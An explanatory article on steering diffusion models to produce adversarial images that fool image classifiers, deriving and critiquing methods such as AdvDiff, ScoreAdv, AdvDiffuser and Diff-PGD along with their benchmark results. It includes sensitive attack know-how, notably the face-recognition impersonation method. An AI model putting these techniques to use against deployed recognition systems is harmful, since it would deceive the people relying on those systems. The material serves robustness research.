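# Steering diffusion models toward a classifier's errors to make natural adversarial images

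## Natural adversarial images and how a diffusion model makes a picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label. One photograph in ImageNet-A, a collection of real pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, shows a school bus on a road lined with snowbanks. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network for labelling photographs, labels this unaltered photograph a snowplow. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) computed which parts of the picture push the network toward the wrong label and found that they are mostly the bus and the snow beside it. They suggest that the network has learned to associate vehicles next to snowbanks with snowplows.

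A natural adversarial image is a real picture that a classifier gets wrong. Finding good ones means sifting through many pictures, so several research groups have tried to generate similar ones. They use a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture is left. At each step they add a small adjustment computed from a classifier. If this works, a person looking at the finished picture still sees, for example, a school bus (the true class), while the classifier under attack (the target model) predicts snowplow (the adversarial class).

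### What counts as an adversarial image

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs for training and comparing classifiers, and its common version has 1,000 classes. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 of those classes so that any confusion among them would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle rather than one breed of terrier for another. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded an image if the networks classified any of ten crops correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Graduate students then picked clear, single-subject pictures from the remainder. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs downloaded, 8,925 passed the filter, and 1,452 remained after a step that limited how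 often any one confusion could appear. The students kept 80 of these. The whole set has 7,500 images.

A newly trained ResNet-50 labels 2.17% of these images correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on the set at roughly 90%. ResNet-50 was bound to do badly because it was used to filter the images. The set is interesting because networks that played no part in the filtering fail too. DenseNet-121 scores around 2%, and DeiT-base, a vision Transformer with a quite different design, scores 28.2%. These models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to how current models would do.

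The usual explanation for why different networks fail on the same photographs is that they rely on shortcut cues, features that go along with a class in the training pictures without being part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues list wood as a cue for nails, feeders for hummingbirds, snow for shovels and dumpsters for garbage trucks. Networks that learn from similar photographs would pick up similar shortcuts. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because it rests on the researchers looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, with heatmaps for a few of them.

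A colour photograph 256 pixels on a side consists of 196,608 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where its top prediction changes from one label to another. The error region for "school bus" contains all the pictures of school buses that the classifier labels as something else.

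Collins and colleagues turn this into three definitions. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal{O}$ an oracle, an imaginary human labeller who is always right. Let $\mathcal{I}_U$ be all the images that the classifier accepts as input, and $\mathcal{I}_N$ the natural ones among them. Then

$$\mathcal{A}_U=\{x\in\mathcal{I}_U : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_C=\{x+\delta\in\mathcal{I}_U : x\in\mathcal{I}_N,\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\}$$

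$$\mathcal{A}_N=\{x\in\mathcal{I}_N : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

The first set holds the unrestricted adversarial examples, which are all the images on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. The second holds the constrained ones, made by adding to a natural image $x$ a change $\delta$ whose size stays under a limit $\epsilon$. A common measure of size is the largest change to any pixel value, and a common limit is 8 on a scale of 255, a change that people rarely notice. The third set holds natural adversarial examples, such as the school bus.

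Under these definitions, every natural example is also a constrained one (take $\delta=0$), and every constrained one is also unrestricted. This nesting depends on how the terms are defined. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier definition that counts a perturbed image only if the classifier got the clean original right. An unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong then no longer qualifies automatically. The meaning of "natural" matters more in practice. No output of a diffusion model is a photograph, so a generated picture can belong to $\mathcal{A}_N$ only if "natural" also covers pictures that could pass for photographs. Papers in this field generally use the word in this broader sense.

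### From pixel limits to generative models

Most early research stayed inside the constrained set because nobody has to check those images by eye. The changes are too small to alter the true class.

Song and colleagues argued that this convenience leaves out attacks that matter. Someone who wants to fool an autonomous car can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new sign, in a different font or a smaller size, that any driver would still recognise. To support the argument, they tested certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction on a given training image. For one such classifier of handwritten digits, the proof guaranteed that perturbations of size 0.1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) could succeed at most 5.8% of the time. Song and colleagues generated new digits from scratch, and the classifier got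 all of them wrong, while human raters agreed that 88.8% of them showed the intended digit. The proof still holds, because it covers only perturbations of existing images.

Results on ImageNet-A support the same conclusion. Adversarial training, the standard defence against small perturbations, trains a network on perturbed images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A photographs correctly, slightly worse than the 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

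Once the pixel limit goes, something else has to keep the picture in its true class. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones; training sets the two against each other. Their variant also takes a class label $y$ as input. They fixed $y$ at the true class and searched for a $z$ that makes this quantity small:

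$$L(z)=L_{\text{fool}}(z)+\lambda_1 L_{\text{near}}(z)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{true}}(z)$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights. The first term is $-\log f(\tilde y\mid g(z,y))$, where $g$ is the generator and $\tilde y$ is the adversarial class. It falls as the target model $f$ becomes more confident in the adversarial class. The second term measures how far, on average, the numbers in $z$ stray beyond a small margin around a random starting point; without it, the search might end at the same picture every time. The third term is $-\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$, which falls when a separate classifier $c$ still predicts the true class. An image can satisfy this extra classifier and still look unrealistic to a person, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, so Song and colleagues paid five people to label each image and took the majority vote. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, by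 Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh, also from 2018, is another early attempt to produce adversarial examples with a generative model.

The method worked on digits and on faces sorted by gender, but much less well on ImageNet. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attribute this to the search. The generator is trained only on random $z$, not on $z$ pushed toward a classifier's errors. The list $z$ is also short compared with a picture, so a small push can change the whole picture. The results are distorted pictures, or pictures that really do show the adversarial class. A diffusion model allows many weak pushes instead of one strong push, and they fit naturally into its equations. Dai and colleagues had an interest in making this case because they were proposing a replacement for GANs, but there is separate evidence for the gap in picture quality. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in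 *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, had already reported better ImageNet pictures from diffusion models than from the best GANs of the day. By June 2026, the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, had catalogued eighteen papers that use diffusion to attack image classifiers.

### Making a picture out of noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most of this work follows. It begins with destruction. Take a clean picture $x_0$ and, over $T$ steps, keep shrinking it slightly and adding a little Gaussian noise, with variance $\beta_t$ at step $t$. There is no need to carry out the steps one at a time, since a single formula leads straight to step $t$:

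$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the picture's weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.28 at the halfway point and about 0.006 at the end, when practically nothing but noise remains.

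To train the network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, we pick a picture, a step $t$ and some noise, and combine them using the formula to get $x_t$. The network then predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

To generate, start from pure noise $x_T$ and work backwards. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution:

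$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z,\qquad \mu_\theta(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

The mean $\mu_\theta$ is the current image minus a portion of the predicted noise. The term $\sigma_t z$ adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues set the variance $\sigma_t^2$ to $\beta_t$ or to a slightly smaller value, and found little difference between the two.

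Two other quantities come out of the same network for free, and guidance relies on both. One is the score, the direction in which the noisy image would have to move to become more probable fastest:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

So predicting the noise amounts to knowing which way "more like a real picture" lies. The other is the clean-image estimate, the model's guess at the finished picture from the noisy one:

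$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate is an application of Tweedie's formula, which recovers the average of the possible clean signals from a noisy signal and its score. Because it averages many possible pictures, the estimate is blurry early on and sharpens as the noise is removed. It is a poorer picture than the full run of steps would give, but it is a far better input than $x_t$ for an ordinary classifier, which has never trained on images full of noise. Collins and colleagues therefore give the classifier this estimate.

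A thousand network evaluations per picture is slow. A later sampler, DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), works with the same trained network and drops the fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0(x_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Each step estimates the clean picture, then adds the predicted noise back at the next, lower level. The same starting noise now always gives the same picture, and the sampler can skip most of the steps. Dhariwal and Nichol got respectable ImageNet pictures with 25 steps. Attacks that start from a given photograph often run the procedure in the opposite direction to find a noise pattern that regenerates the photograph.

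Running diffusion on a compressed version of the image also reduces computation. In latent diffusion, an encoder compresses the image into a smaller array, the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder converts the result back to a full-size image. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, works this way. To use a classifier during generation, one then has to decode the clean-image estimate before classifying it, and carry the gradient back through both the classifier and the decoder.

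### Steering with and without a classifier

Left alone, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet produces a picture of anything in ImageNet. Dhariwal and Nichol steered it toward a chosen class $y$ with a method they named classifier guidance. By Bayes' rule, the distribution for the next image given the class is proportional to the ordinary one multiplied by $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$, the probability that a classifier gives to $y$. The logarithm of the ordinary distribution is a quadratic curve centred on $\mu$. Over a step as small as these, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line. A quadratic plus a straight line is the same quadratic with its centre moved, so all that changes is the mean:

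$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

$\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule gives $s=1$. A larger $s$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$, which concentrates the results on pictures for which the classifier assigns very high probability to $y$. DDIM has no random step whose mean could be shifted, so guidance instead subtracts $s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ from the noise prediction.

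Dhariwal and Nichol found that a scale of 1 was too weak for a model trained without labels. Their classifier gave the requested classes around 50% probability, yet the pictures did not show those classes to the eye. At higher scales the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures matched. The scale costs variety, as their ImageNet results show:

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
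|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, takes both into account. It passes two sets of images through a network called Inception-V3, summarises each set's internal features by a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, and computes

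$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means two sets of images are more alike. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an FID of about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test photographs, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. Small samples greatly inflate FID, so scores are comparable only when computed from similar numbers of images.

Classifier guidance needs a classifier that has trained on noisy images, because noisy images are what it will have to judge. It also looks a good deal like an attack. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) even uses the name "adversarial gradient" for the classifier term in perfectly ordinary generation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, took the resemblance seriously enough to wonder whether guided pictures score well on FID partly because they fool classifiers, given that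 FID itself relies on one. (Dhariwal and Nichol, for their part, reported raising the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples.)

The alternative that Ho and Salimans proposed has no classifier in it. During training they sometimes replace the class label with a blank, so one network learns to predict noise both with a condition $c$ and without. In generation they exaggerate the difference:

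$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

At $w=0$ this is plain conditional generation, and larger values push the picture further toward the features that distinguish the condition. (Some papers write the scale as $\omega=1+w$, so that plain generation has scale 1.) The condition can be a class or a text prompt. Ho and Salimans took the idea from the gradient of an implicit classifier, $p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$, but since the two predictions come from an unconstrained network, their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Attacks on classifiers typically combine classifier-free guidance, which keeps the picture in its true class, with the target model's gradient, which pulls it toward the adversarial class.

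### Describing and scoring an attack

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients. It is black-box if the attacker can at most submit pictures and read the answers. A black-box attacker often computes gradients on another classifier, the surrogate model, and hopes the resulting pictures also fool the target. A targeted attack aims for one particular adversarial class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

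The attack success rate is the share of generated pictures that the target model misclassifies, though some papers count only those it assigns to the chosen adversarial class. Both definitions assume that the picture still shows its true class. The target model can also make errors without an attack. ResNet-50 misclassified 5.3% of the clean photographs that Collins and colleagues used as a baseline.

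An adversarial image transfers if it was made with one model's gradients and also fools another model. Images made with constrained perturbations often transfer poorly. Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50's gradients to perturb photographs with PGD, a standard constrained method. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the perturbed photographs, while Inception-v3 misclassified 11.8%, up from 7.6% of the clean photographs.

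## Adding the classifier's gradient to each denoising step

Classifier guidance shifts each denoising step toward a class that the picture should show. Adversarial guidance applies the same shift for a class that the picture should not show. In AdvDiff, the method of Dai and colleagues, the diffusion model first takes an ordinary step toward the true class $y$ by classifier-free guidance, which gives $x_{t-1}$. The target model's gradient then moves this image slightly toward the adversarial class $y_a$:

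$$x'_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x\log p_f(y_a\mid x)\big|_{x=x_{t-1}}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the step, $s$ is the guidance scale and $p_f(y_a\mid\cdot)$ is the target model's probability for the adversarial class. The method needs no training, but it does require a diffusion model that accepts class labels and a classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute.

### Where the formula comes from

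The next image should meet two conditions: the picture shows $y$, and the target model labels it $y_a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y,y_a)=\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\;p(y_a\mid x_{t-1},x_t,y)}{p(y_a\mid x_t,y)}$$

The denominator does not contain $x_{t-1}$, so it is constant within one step. The factor $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)$ is the ordinary denoising step for the true class, a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2$ and a mean $\mu$ that comes from classifier-free guidance.

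The remaining factor becomes simpler if we assume that the two labels are independent given the noisy image. Once $x_{t-1}$ is known, $y$ and $x_t$ then add no information about $y_a$, and the factor reduces to $p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$. If $y_a$ means the label of the noisy image itself, the assumption holds because the classifier receives only that image. But the attacker cares about the label of the finished image. The same noisy image is more likely to end up labeled "snowplow" if the remaining steps turn it into a snowplow than if they turn it into a school bus. The true class therefore carries information about the final label, especially in the early steps, when noise hides nearly everything. Dai and colleagues condition on $y_a$ alone and use the true class only through $\mu$, without stating the assumption.

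Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y,y_a)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})+\text{const}$$

The classifier's term could have any shape. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\mu$ replaces it with a straight line:

$$\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})\approx\log p_f(y_a\mid\mu)+(x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\log p_f(y_a\mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

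This relies on small steps. If $x_{t-1}$ stays close to $\mu$, the classifier's curve hardly bends over the distance in question. Completing the square then absorbs the line into the Gaussian:

$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+(x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\sigma_t^2\|g\|^2}{2}$$

The last term does not depend on $x_{t-1}$, so dropping it leaves a Gaussian with mean $\mu+\sigma_t^2 g$ and the same variance. The scale $s$ multiplies the shift $\sigma_t^2 g$, as in classifier guidance.

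AdvDiff draws $x_{t-1}$ first and computes the gradient there instead of at $\mu$, which again relies on the steps being small. In DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, $x_{t-1}$ and $\mu$ are the same point, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*.

The formula also assumes that $p_f$ means something on a noisy image. Unlike the classifier in ordinary classifier guidance, the target of an attack has usually trained only on clean ones. Dai and colleagues found that guidance has little effect in the early steps, and they suggest training a separate classifier for those. The variance makes matters worse. On the usual schedule it is 200 times larger at the noisy end than at the clean end, so the formula gives the gradient most weight where the classifier can make least of the image. (Even on a clean image, the gradient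 may produce a hidden perturbation rather than a visible change.)

### One step in one dimension

Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$, and images of the true class follow a standard normal distribution. The target model is a logistic curve of slope 4 with its decision boundary at 2:

$$p_f(y_a\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-2)}}$$

About 2.3% of true-class images lie beyond 2, and these are the classifier's natural errors. The gradient of the log-probability is $4\,(1-p_f)$.

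Suppose an ordinary denoising step lands on $x=1$. The classifier gives the adversarial class a probability of 1.8% there, so the gradient is $4\times0.982\approx3.93$. With $s=1$ and $\sigma_t^2=0.01$, roughly its value halfway through the usual schedule, the shift is $0.01\times3.93\approx0.039$. The image moves to 1.039 and the probability rises to 2.1%.

That is less than the 0.1 standard deviation of the random noise in the same step. But the noise can go either way, while the shift always points toward the boundary. In this example the diffusion model's mean is $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_t$, which pulls an image at 1 back by only 0.005, so the image drifts outward. The gradient shrinks beyond the boundary, to 0.07 at $x=3$.

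The straight-line approximation changes the variance of the step by at most about 4%, because the classifier's log-probability has a curvature of at most 4, compared with $1/\sigma_t^2=100$ for the Gaussian. Noise is a bigger problem. At the halfway step, an image at 1 is mostly noise, and the finished picture could be almost anywhere in the true class. The right gradient for the finished picture's label would be about 0.5, but a classifier that treats the noisy image as a clean one gives 3.93.

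What if every assumption held? At $s=1$ the finished images would follow the density

$$p(x)\propto e^{-x^2/2}\,p_f(y_a\mid x)$$

With these numbers the density is exactly symmetric around 2, so half the images would still get the true label. This happens because Bayes' rule treats the label as a random draw from the classifier's probabilities, whereas in practice the classifier always returns its top prediction. An image to which the classifier gives a 40% chance of $y_a$ still gets some weight under Bayes' rule, but it doesn't add to the attack success rate. An attacker therefore has good reason to use a larger scale than Bayes' rule prescribes.

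### The AdvDiff algorithm

AdvDiff runs the guided process several times and changes the starting noise between runs:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$.
2. At each step, predict the noise with and without the true class, combine the predictions by classifier-free guidance, and sample $x_{t-1}$.
3. Add $\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$ and continue to the next step.
4. When the picture $x_0$ is finished, classify it, and keep it if the target model predicts $y_a$.
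5. Add $\bar\sigma_T^2\,a\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$ to $x_T$ and go back to step 2, for $N$ rounds in all.

The number $a$ is a separate scale for the starting noise, and $\bar\sigma_T^2=1-\bar\alpha_T$ is practically 1. With DDIM, the gradient goes into the noise prediction instead, as in ordinary classifier guidance.

Step 5 has the advantage that $x_0$ is a clean picture, the kind of input the classifier was trained on. Dai and colleagues justify the update in the same way as the step-by-step guidance, with Bayes' rule and a Taylor expansion, this time around $x_T=x_0$. But the approximation is reliable only if $x_T$ and $x_0$ are close, and a finished picture is far from pure noise. The update also uses the gradient at $x_0$ in place of the gradient with respect to $x_T$, which would require back-propagation through every denoising step. It seems better to regard the update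 as a heuristic that adds a faint pattern favouring the adversarial class to the noise, in the hope that some of it survives denoising.

In their tests, more rounds raised the success rate but somewhat reduced image quality. Part of the gain may come simply from having more attempts, since the algorithm keeps any image that fools the classifier. They recommend few rounds because guidance within the steps already succeeds most of the time.

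### AdvDiff's results on digits and photographs

Dai and colleagues first tested AdvDiff on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, using 500 denoising steps with $N=10$, $s=0.5$ and $a=1$. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of LeNet-5 (a small early network) and ResNet-18. AdvDiff fooled the ordinary networks 94.2% and 92.1% of the time, and the adversarially trained ones 88.6% and 86.5%. PGD, the standard pixel attack, fooled the ordinary networks more often (over 99%) but the adversarially trained ones only 25.6% and 20.8% of the time. The GAN search of Song and colleagues fooled the ordinary LeNet-5 88.5% of the time and the adversarially trained one 79.4%.

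Some of these successes were not classifier errors, because the image really did show the wrong digit. Twenty people checked for such images and flagged 102 of 1,000 from AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 from the GAN search. AdvDiff's 94.2% success rate is therefore too high, though by much less than the GAN search's rate.

For ImageNet they used a latent diffusion model with 200 DDIM steps, $N=5$, $s=0.7$ and $a=0.5$. The comparison included the GAN search, which they ran on BigGAN, and two earlier diffusion attacks, AdvDiffuser (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) and DiffAttack. The untargeted version of AdvDiff pushes away from the true class instead of toward a chosen wrong one.

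| Method | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on adversarially trained ResNet-50 | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN search (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 81.5% | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 90.6% | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 20.5 | 28.2 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 94.5% | 22.8 | 9.6 |

Without any attack, the diffusion model had an FID of 12.3, so AdvDiff's guidance worsens it by about 4 points. Dai and colleagues conclude that a shift derived from the diffusion equations damages pictures less than the projected gradient steps of earlier methods. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser are untargeted attacks and should be compared with the last row, where DiffAttack has the better FID. The AdvDiffuser figures also come from Dai and colleagues' own reimplementation.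 Still, AdvDiff was three to four times faster than either.

The untargeted version shows what happens when the push no longer comes from the derivation. It uses $-\nabla\log p_f(y\mid x)$, the direction in which the true class becomes less probable. In the one-dimensional example this gradient is $4\,p_f$, which is tiny at 1, where the image needs a push, and close to 4 at $x=3$, where it has already crossed the boundary. At scale 1 the target density becomes

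$$e^{-x^2/2}\left(1+e^{4(x-2)}\right)=e^{-x^2/2}+e^{-(x-4)^2/2}$$

This is an equal mixture of the original true-class images and a second group centred on 4, further out than almost any real image of the class. Real classifiers have many classes and less regular gradients, but a similar effect may explain the rise in FID from 16.2 to 22.8. However, the untargeted images transfer far better. Those made with ResNet-50's gradients fooled the larger ResNet-152 52.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the targeted version.

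### ScoreAdv and its version for faces

In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) keep AdvDiff's update formula and its update to the starting noise, but they derive the formula a little differently. They take the output of the ordinary denoising step as given and look for a nearby image that the target model assigns to the adversarial class. They then use Bayes' rule, a Taylor expansion and a completed square to arrive at the same shift.

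The settings differ, with 1,000 denoising steps, 3 rounds, and a scale of 0.3 for the guidance within steps and 0.8 for the starting noise. The diffusion model is the one Dhariwal and Nichol released. The main addition is an optional reference image, with a saliency map that determines which parts of it to carry over into the new picture.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, Huang and Tang measured a success rate of 97.6% against ResNet-50, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff. Against ViT-B, a vision Transformer, AdvDiff did slightly better, with 90.1% to 88.7%. Both methods use the same update formula, so the differences must come from something else, such as the reference image or the settings. Their 92.1% for AdvDiff is also well below the 99.8% that its developers reported for the same kind of network, so these rates depend a good deal on who runs the test and how.

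Face recognition needs a different signal because it has no fixed list of classes. A recognition model compares two photographs and returns a similarity, and the attacker wants the generated face to match a photograph $x_{\text{tar}}$ of someone else. ScoreAdv replaces the class probability with this similarity, and feeds the model the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p_f(x_{\text{tar}}\mid\hat x_0)$$

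where $\bar x_{t-1}$ is the output of the ordinary step. Huang and Tang use the estimate because the recognition model trained on clean photographs. The same is true of ImageNet classifiers, yet ScoreAdv gives those the noisy image. The face version also takes the gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$ and applies it directly to the noisy image. This avoids back-propagation through the diffusion network, but it is no longer quite the gradient that the derivation calls for.

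They tested the face version on 1,000 photographs from two collections of faces. On one, Labeled Faces in the Wild, images made with the gradients of a recognition model called IR152 fooled that model 98.9% of the time. The same images fooled FaceNet 83.9% of the time and MobileFace 97.5%, while the best rival attacks reached 26.3% and 24.0%. Gaps this wide are a reason for some suspicion. The face results are only success rates, and a generated face that really does look like the second person would also count as a success.

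### Other ways to insert the signal

AdvDiffuser runs a complete pixel attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), within each denoising step. PGD repeatedly moves an image along the sign of the loss gradient and pulls it back whenever it is more than a set distance from its starting point. Chen and colleagues denoise the image by one step, then run PGD on the result until the target model misclassifies it or PGD reaches its iteration limit, before the next denoising step. The permitted distance is a fixed fraction of the noise schedule's value for that step, so the perturbations shrink as the image becomes clean. For ImageNet, they used 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD iterations in each.

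Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, AdvDiff's push shrinks as the classifier's probability rises, while PGD takes steps of the same length until it reaches its limit or the prediction changes. There is also no formula for the distribution of the finished pictures. The method relies on later denoising steps to remove whatever looks unnatural. This can work well. Against an adversarially trained gender classifier, AdvDiffuser generated faces from scratch with a 99.1% success rate and an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for the GAN search.

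*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reverses this arrangement. Its method, Diff-PGD, runs PGD on a given photograph and uses the diffusion model inside each iteration. It adds some noise to the current image, denoises it, and feeds the result to the classifier. It then backpropagates the gradient through the denoising steps to the current image. PGD uses this gradient to update the image, keeping every pixel within 16 of its original value on a scale of 255. The main experiments used ten iterations with three denoising steps each.

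The attack produces two images, a perturbed photograph that stays within the pixel limit and a cleaned version that looks more natural. Both are hard to repair by denoising because the attack already optimises through a denoiser. When Xue and colleagues put a diffusion-based cleaning step in front of ResNet-50, ordinary PGD succeeded 35% of the time, the perturbed photographs 88% and the cleaned versions 72%. Back-propagating through the diffusion network takes a lot of time and memory. Treating the derivative of the denoising steps as a constant cut the time by half and the memory by three quarters, and the success rate stayed high.

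A different approach starts with the distribution that the finished pictures should follow, and only then asks how to sample from it. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, define it as a product:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_a)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}\propto e^{-c\,\ell(x,y_a)}$ gives higher probability to images with a low classification loss $\ell$ for the adversarial class. If that loss is cross-entropy, $p_{\text{vic}}$ is proportional to $p_f(y_a\mid x)^c$, so $c$ acts as a guidance scale. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives higher probability to images that resemble a given original $x_{\text{ori}}$. A Gaussian around the original gives the traditional attack, which penalises squared pixel differences. Zhang and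 colleagues replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original alone, so an image counts as close to the original if the model assigns it high probability. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) builds on the same product of distributions and takes the view that choosing a distance distribution implicitly defines a measure of distance.

Sampling from the product leads back to a familiar formula. Each denoising step shifts its mean by

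$$\frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\,g,\qquad g=-\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\ell(\hat x_0,y_a)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and the classifier receives the clean-image estimate. The new part is the division by the number of steps $T$. In AdvDiff's derivation, each step multiplies the density by $p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})/p_f(y_a\mid x_t)$. Over the whole run these fractions cancel, and only $p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$ is left, apart from a term for the starting noise. Zhang and colleagues have no denominators to cancel, so they give each step the $T$-th root of the victim distribution instead. One consequence is that their $c=10$ and AdvDiff's $s=0.7$ are not on the same scale.

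In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs without people in them, the method fooled ResNet-50 on 84.5%, 88.4% and 91.3% of images at $c=5$, 10 and 20. People who saw the original next to the altered version picked the wrong one as altered in 31.2%, 28.3% and 25.4% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. A rival attack that recolours images succeeded 94.2% of the time but misled people in only 2.6% of cases. The method is slow because every photograph needs its own fine-tuned model.

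In *DiffAdvMAP* (ICML 2025), Pan, Chen and Zhang also begin with a target distribution. The name refers to maximum a posteriori estimation, which means finding the most probable answer given prior knowledge and evidence. The prior is the distribution of real images that the diffusion model has learned. An adversarial constraint requires the classifier to give the wrong label, and a reconstruction constraint keeps the picture consistent with given material when the attack requires it, so one framework can serve several kinds of attack. Pan et al. reported a better balance of image quality, flexibility and transfer on ImageNet than earlier unrestricted attacks.

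The weight on the adversarial constraint matters in any method of this kind. In the one-dimensional example, the most probable image under $e^{-x^2/2}\,p_f(y_a\mid x)$ is $x=2$, exactly on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. A heavier weight on the classifier's term is needed to move the most probable image into the error region.

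## Why the classifier's gradient can leave a hidden perturbation

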